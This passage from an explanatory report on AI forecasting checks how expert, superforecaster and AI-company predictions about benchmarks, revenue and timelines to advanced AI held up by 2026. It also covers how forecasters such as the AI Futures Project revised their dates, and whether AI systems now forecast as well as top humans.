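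The comparison is useful but informal. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and evidence of fast progress supports his own March 2025 article, which argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He says his panel forecasts were rushed and the figures in the article weren't formal forecasts. The leaders' promises varied in precision and didn't come from a shared list of questions.

Checking forecasts before their deadline also turns up more underestimates than overestimates, even among forecasters with no bias. A forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 fails as soon as a model scores much higher, which happened a year early, whereas a forecast that is too high can't fail until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but nobody could count it as a miss yet.

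The AI Digest survey doesn't have this problem, because all its deadlines had passed. Its respondents were roughly right about benchmarks and much too low on revenue, while LEAP's panel was too low on both. This suggests Todd is right about the general direction, at least for experts and superforecasters. Some of the misses were also so large that bad timing is unlikely to explain them.

Todd traces his early errors to two habits. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the speed-up didn't last. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal steps. In the early stages of a benchmark, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. After four doublings, a score of 2% becomes 32%, but someone who adds two points each time predicts 10%. Todd had corrected both habits by the end of 2025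 and thinks his later forecasts were better.

### Whether revenue answers the doubts about benchmarks

Sceptics can accept all of these results and reply that forecasters underestimated only how good AI would become at tests. Patel observed that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expected, but more useful as fast as people with long timelines expected. Epoch AI thought the AI Digest results largely supported this, with revenue as a possible exception.

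Revenue is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that high scores don't lead to anything people will pay for. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The AI Futures Project estimates that in other respects events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

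Measured effects on jobs and economic output have been small, as most forecasters, including Todd, expected. This is compatible with customers paying AI companies $100 billion a year, which is about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion of goods and services the United States produces annually. Some of that money also comes from abroad. AI companies could grow several times larger before national statistics clearly showed it. Payments also reflect what customers hope to gain, not only what they have gained, and some firms will drop tools they are now trying out.

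Neither result does much to settle the longer-range dispute. Kokotajlo expected widely useful assistants to arrive only a year or two before superintelligence, so a labour market with little disruption in 2026 is compatible with his view. The revenue is compatible with Erdil's current view, because he shortened his timeline after underestimating it. Employment in 2028 would be a better test, since forecasters with short timelines expect AI to be able to do most office work by about then.

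### Who changed their forecasts

Researchers can also check how people respond when their forecasts are wrong. A forecaster who keeps moving dates in the same direction should have moved them further the first time. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions.

| When | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 to April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 | Later |
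| December 2025 | A new model dated full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one | Later |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Earlier |
| August 2026 | Forecasts became slightly shorter | Earlier |
| November 2026 | All the authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Earlier |

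Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the scenario kept its 2027 date because Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely single year. Many readers missed the distinction between that year and his overall forecast. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the December revision as a delay to a "doom timeline". Kokotajlo had written that his timelines were longer than 2027 when the scenario came out and were now a bit longer still, at around 2030.

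According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group lengthened its forecast that winter largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. This lower expectation turned out to be the group's most important mistake. The METR report that surprised the group in November 2026 was about this kind of speed-up.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Ten doublings, which would take the horizon from 1.5 hours to about nine months of full-time work, take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at the new one. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling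 time, that brings the date forward by about another six months. New measurements can confirm or refute the doubling time, but the required horizon is mostly a judgement, and someone less impressed by Opus 4.6 could use the same data and keep a later date.

In November, the group kept its existing model and looked only at the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of the speed-up. These gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland and colleagues report that simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves less trust, because the model had given such a speed-up a very low probability, and the few simulations that contained one may have produced it for the wrong reasons. The agreement among the simpler methods is better evidence, although several of them rely on what Anthropic and its staff have reported.

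Patel changed his mind more. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics.

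thezvi agrees with the direction of these November revisions but thinks many of them were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months. He also worries that some people overreacted and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Waiting for METR was reasonable for anyone who discounts what companies say about their own progress, but mathematics had been advancing in public all year.

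LEAP's panelists changed much less between summer 2025 and spring 2026. When they repeated their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, 15% of participants raised theirs by more than one point on the ten-point scale and 11% lowered theirs by as much. The shift is clearer in the outcome each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century", comparable in impact to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade", comparable to credit cards, to "technology of the century".

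Doubts that benchmarks lead to economic change may explain why panelists did not revise their forecasts about society more after just seeing AI beat their benchmark forecasts. The survey also took place before the mathematics results and the METR report. A third round would show whether those had more effect.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that falling survey medians may reflect an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away, rather than a response to evidence. The 2023 and 2024 surveys fit that habit, with median forecasts that put HLMI 24 and 18 years away, but the 2016 median was 45 years away. LEAP could help settle this by showing whether the people who revise their forecasts are the ones whose earlier forecasts were wrong.

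### Whether AI systems forecast AI better

AI systems now predict general events about as well as the best people. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated the trend on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions, and estimated in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that language models could match expert forecasters in about a year. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose performance on an earlier set of the questions was already statistically indistinguishable from the median of about eight superforecasters per question. By July 2026, the institute had concluded that AI had probably matched expert forecasters, slightly earlier than it had projected.

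Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's scores, where zero means the two teams did equally well. The scores rose from −20 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, too close to zero to show that either team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

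Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and it did within months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests a possible reason. The main advantage of AI forecasters is that they can research past cases far more thoroughly than a person can. That helps with elections or oil prices, but no AI had solved a Millennium problem before 2026, so the historical record pointed to a low probability.

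Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI. An outcome with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and since AI results move together, a few fast years can make a good forecaster look bad on dozens of questions. Yet people underestimated AI in 2022, 2025 and 2026, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. To test which explanation is right, researchers could score AI systems on a large set of AI questions chosen in advance and compare them with a rule that extends the latest trend.

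Forecasting AI timelines also requires skills that current contests barely test. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and Hindustan Times reports that capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check them over several years. The search for cruxes depends on conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these in about 2025, the systems did much worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is running an experiment to measure the gap and expects results within a few months.
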